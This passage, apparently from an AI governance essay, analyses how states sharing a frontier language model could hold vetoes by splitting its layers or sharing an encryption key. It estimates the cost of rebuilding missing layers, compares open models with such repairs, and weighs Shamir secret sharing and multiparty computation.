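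The earlier rough calculation, in which neighbours train a replacement block on recorded activations, gave a completion cost of about 0.3%. That would be $1.5 million and three days on 10,000 chips, well within a secret budget. The 60% figure is 200 times higher, and no published experiment shows where between the two the cost of replacing a missing fifth of a language model would fall.

The table also leaves out failed attempts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 10% of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024, and 12% and 23% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in recent periods. The rest went mostly to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A coalition would also need experiments to find a good way to replace its missing layers. If the repair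 cost 60% as much as training from scratch with the known recipe, and the experiments cost the same again, training from scratch would be cheaper. But the coalition could do much of this work in advance on small open models, without touching the joint model or arousing suspicion.

### Breaking the agreement, starting again or using an open model

In compute alone, breaking the agreement never costs more than training from scratch, because retraining every layer is itself one way to complete a model. The four states could also leave the project openly and train a new model together. They would choose to break the agreement instead only if

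P < (1 − m) × F / 4

where F is the cost of the full run and P is the penalty that each state expects for the breach, such as sanctions, lost access to future models or damaged trust. For Grok 4's cost, the right-hand side is $116 million at m = 5%, $80 million at 35% and $49 million at 60%. These sums are small for most governments. A state should therefore worry more about the time its partners could save, which on 100,000 chips would be 97, 67 or 41 days.

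A state that defected alone would be much worse off. Xu and colleagues found that the head start from a few trained layers was small. State E would have only 20 of the 100 layers, so it would have to pay close to the full $490 million.

Open models offer another way round a veto, since anyone can download their weights. Their value to the coalition depends on how far they lag behind the joint model. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If an open model matches the frontier of t years ago, its training took about 5⁻ᵗ as much compute as the joint model's. Suppose the coalition could close the gap simply by adding the missing compute. The cost, as a fraction of a full run, would be

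1 − 5⁻ᵗ

| Lag of the best open model | Cost of catching up | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | $162 million |
| 6 months | 55% | $271 million |
| 12 months | 80% | $392 million |

With a three-month lag, starting from the open model would be slightly cheaper than a 35% repair. With a six-month lag, the repair would be cheaper at 35% but not at 60%, and with a one-year lag it would be cheaper in all three scenarios. The open model also carries no penalty, so a state might prefer it even when it costs somewhat more.

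The formula is crude. It treats all progress as extra compute, while the figures for Claude suggest that better methods also account for much of it. Adding compute to a finished model may not work as well as planning a larger one from the start. However, followers can copy methods that leading companies paid to discover, which would make catching up cheaper than the table suggests. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

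The comparison also changes with time. A joint model that is a year ahead of open models at release may be six months ahead when E first uses its veto, and level with them a year later. Unless the partners keep training, E's shard will eventually protect a model no better than those anyone can download.

### Veto against repair

A high completion cost strengthens each state's veto, but it also lets one state ruin the model for everybody. Suppose a new government in E deletes layers 81 to 100, or a fire destroys them. At a completion cost of 5%, the other states could restore the model for $25 million. At 60%, they would need nearly $300 million and two months on 100,000 chips. If the model earned money or ran public services, the interruption could cost more than the repair.

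Martic and colleagues noticed this choice in 2018 and suggested designing networks to be either easy to complete, for robustness, or hard to complete, for shared control. Because a computer can measure how hard a trial network is to complete, an automated search could look for designs of either kind. For large models, though, every trial would need a full training run and several repairs, so the search would have to use small networks, and its results might not carry over to large ones.

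No network design can fully protect both the states' ability to repair the model after losing a shard and each state's power to veto its use. If E destroys its shard, A, B, C and D need to repair the model with the layers, data and records they have. They would have the same resources if E had vetoed a use of the model, so any repair that works after the loss would also let them get round the veto.

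E can guard against accidents by keeping several copies of its layers in different places, or by giving its partners an encrypted copy and keeping the key. Neither works if E destroys the shard on purpose, because E would also destroy the copies or the key. The five could instead give an outside body, such as a neutral state, a sealed copy to release only if E's layers are gone. But that body would have to decide whether E had destroyed its shard or only switched it off, and if it sided with the other four, E would lose its veto.

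If the partners expect accidents or political upheaval more than deliberate breaches, being able to recover missing weights easily may even suit them. E would know that it could not stop its partners for good by withholding its shard, but they would have to break the agreement visibly, and E might have a few weeks to respond.

### Who should hold the first layers

States that hold equal numbers of layers do not have equal vetoes. Based on the attacks by Huang and colleagues, state A would probably have the strongest veto of the five. The other states could average the surrounding layers to get a starting point for replacing the layers held by B, C or D, but not those held by A or E.

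The 2018 experiments with game-playing agents gave similar results. With joint retraining, restoring the first layer of A3C took 92% of the original training, compared with 11% for the part of its last stage that estimates how well a game is going. Keeping the surviving weights fixed lowered the first layer's figure to 66%. In ResNet50, however, the first layer was the easiest to restore to 90% of full performance, taking only 2% of the original training. Martic and colleagues suggest that residual connections spread simple and complex features across the whole network, which makes a layer's position matter less. Language models have residual connections too, so the evidence that their first layers are especially hard to restore comes mainly from the language-model experiments.

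A sensible rule would be to give the first layers to the state with the least other power over its partners. A state that hosts the data centres can already switch the model off, and one with many chips can threaten to train its own. A small state that contributed money and data has no comparable power. If it held the first layers, the others would have more reason to keep it in the project.

The disadvantage is that A's layers receive the text of every question. Partners might not want any single state to read their requests, particularly those from their ministries or armed forces. Taking turns holding A's layers would spread this access among the states, but they could then keep their old layers as substitutes, as they could whenever the boundaries move.

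The states could also make the shards unequal in size. If two layers at the start are as hard to replace as twenty in the middle, A might hold two or three and the others about 24 each. Before fixing the boundaries, the states would need to estimate how hard each shard would be to replace by testing smaller models with the same design. They could not estimate this by counting weights, because Martic and colleagues found that a shard's size had little influence on the difficulty.

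### What reinforcement learning changes

Many of the repair experiments measured how well a model predicted text. That measure barely reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, which now uses a large part of companies' training compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* about pre-training loss, the text-prediction error that perplexity also expresses. He writes that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

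IT之家 reports figures from his comparison of OpenAI's models. The scores are on an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text almost equally well before reinforcement learning, yet their scores differ by 22 points. A coalition could fully restore its model's perplexity and still have something closer to GPT-4o than to o3. Completion costs measured by perplexity are therefore probably too low for abilities that come from reinforcement learning.

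The amount of reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes from OpenAI's data that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pre-training. Pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so the balance may shift back.

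The cost to a coalition of rebuilding missing layers depends on its records. The only direct measurement comes from a 2018 test of the Atari agent Rainbow. Restoring one of its first three layers took 70% to 71% of the original training when the agent had to collect new experience, and 39% to 52% when it could use the trained agent's stored play. Suppose a $490 million run was split evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and repairing the pre-training cost 35% of the original amount. If repeating the reinforcement learning cost 70% of the original amount, the whole repair would cost $257 million. If records lowered that share to 40%, it would cost $184 million.

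Former partners could save more than this, since they can train directly on the intact model's written solutions, whereas Rainbow still had to learn by playing. Nepal's results suggest that reinforcement learning does not change which layers matter most for mathematics, so the four remaining shards may preserve much of what the model learned from it. But repeating reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning they give two lower ranges, 5% to 20% and 1% to 10%, because much of the time goes to generating answers. A coalition without records would therefore need more chip-hours than a count of arithmetic operations suggests.

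A project that wanted strong vetoes could limit who keeps the trained model's answers. Each state would have to delete its copies, but its partners cannot verify that it has done so, and ordinary users would still collect answers.

### Sharing a key instead of the layers

The partners can encrypt the whole model and divide the short decryption key among themselves with Shamir's secret sharing. They then do not have to guess how hard it would be to recover missing weights.

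Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of the five states should be able to recover it. A computer picks two random numbers, here 2 and 5, and uses them in the formula

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 5x² (mod 13)

where "mod 13" means keeping only the remainder after division by 13. State A receives f(1), B receives f(2), and so on, and the computer deletes the formula.

| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
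| Share | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

The key is f(0). Three points determine a formula of this kind, so any three states can work it out. For A, B and C,

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 15 + 6 = −6 = 7 (mod 13)

If A and B try this alone, they get 3 − 15 + f(3), but they don't know f(3), which is C's share. It could be any number from 0 to 12, and each gives a different key, so all thirteen keys remain equally likely, as they were before A and B compared their shares. A real key has about 77 decimal digits instead of one, and the arithmetic uses a similarly large prime number.

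The trade-off between veto and repair reappears here, but now the states can choose it exactly.

| Shares needed | States that can block decryption together | Lost shares that the key survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |

If five states each hold a share of the encryption key, a single state has a veto only when all five shares are needed to decrypt the model, and then losing one share makes the encrypted model useless. As long as the encryption held, four states that had never held the decrypted model would have to train from scratch, at a completion cost of 1. If the states instead split the model's layers, they would learn how strong a veto was only when somebody tried to override it.

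The protection ends when the states use the key, because whoever runs the decrypted model may be able to copy it. Whoever encrypts the model also has it unencrypted beforehand. Secret sharing therefore suits a model that the states store and rarely use.

### Computing on weights that nobody holds

In principle, the states need never decrypt. As with the random numbers r and s earlier, they can divide every weight into random pieces and run the model on the pieces. Adding is easy, since each state adds its own pieces. Multiplying a weight by an activation is harder because both numbers are secret. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the standard method, which uses three prepared random numbers a, b and c, where c = ab, and divides those into pieces too. To multiply w by x, the states reveal only the masked differences ε = w − a and δ = x − b. The product is then

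w·x = c + ε·b + δ·a + ε·δ

With w = 6, x = 4, a = 2, b = 1 and c = 2, the differences w − a and x − b are 4 and 3, and the sum is 2 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 24. Each state computes its own piece of this sum, so no state sees 6, 4 or 24. The states need fresh random numbers for new values and must exchange messages before every step that depends on an earlier product.

Steps other than simple sums and products use the most resources. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a hybrid that uses shares for the large matrix multiplications and a heavier cryptographic method for the nonlinear steps. According to the paper, the size of language models magnifies the overhead.

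*Federated Inference* (2026) measured small networks on a laptop and found that computing on shares took about 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary computing, even with a single party and no network delay. At that rate, a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take 8 to 33 minutes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gave a roughly similar figure, a hundredfold slowdown, in 2024, so the overhead doesn't seem to have fallen much.

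Communication adds to this, since older protocols send more than 16 bytes for each multiplication, according to Martic and colleagues. A model with 70 billion weights needs about as many multiplications per token, so each token would require over a terabyte of traffic. Newer protocols mask whole tables of numbers at once and send far less. Still, *SharedRequest* (2026) found that four such systems needed much more communication than methods that only disguise the user's text, although the four used smaller models such as BERT-base. The number of exchanges also matters between distant states. Two per layer were already enough to make splitting every layer impractical, and the nonlinear steps need more.

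Researchers have made the problem easier by shrinking the model. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) uses one-bit weights and four-bit activations, shared among three parties. No party learns anything about the weights as long as all of them follow the protocol, but few governments would accept that condition without checks. Each party holds two of the three random pieces, so any two parties could combine theirs to recover the weights. States that want individual vetoes need a version that requires every piece. The number of partners is less of an obstacle, at least in research, since *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested computations among 11 to 63 parties over a simulated long-distance connection.

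As a compromise, the five states could share only the first two layers in this way and split the other 98 among themselves. The first two layers account for about 2% of the model's computation. Sharing them would multiply that by 50 to 200, adding one to four times the computation needed to run the whole model normally. A few dozen exchanges per token would take about a second. Every state would have a veto over the first two layers, which seem hardest to replace, as well as over its own block, and no single state would need to read all the questions.

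Training would be the expensive part. If one state trained the first two layers and divided them into shares afterwards, it could keep a copy. To prevent that, the partners would have to train those layers on shares from the start. With the same overhead, a $490 million run would cost roughly $1 billion to $2.5 billion. The extra expense would make sense only if the first layers are as hard to replace as the small-budget attacks suggest, so the partners should test that with much larger attack budgets before paying for such a run.
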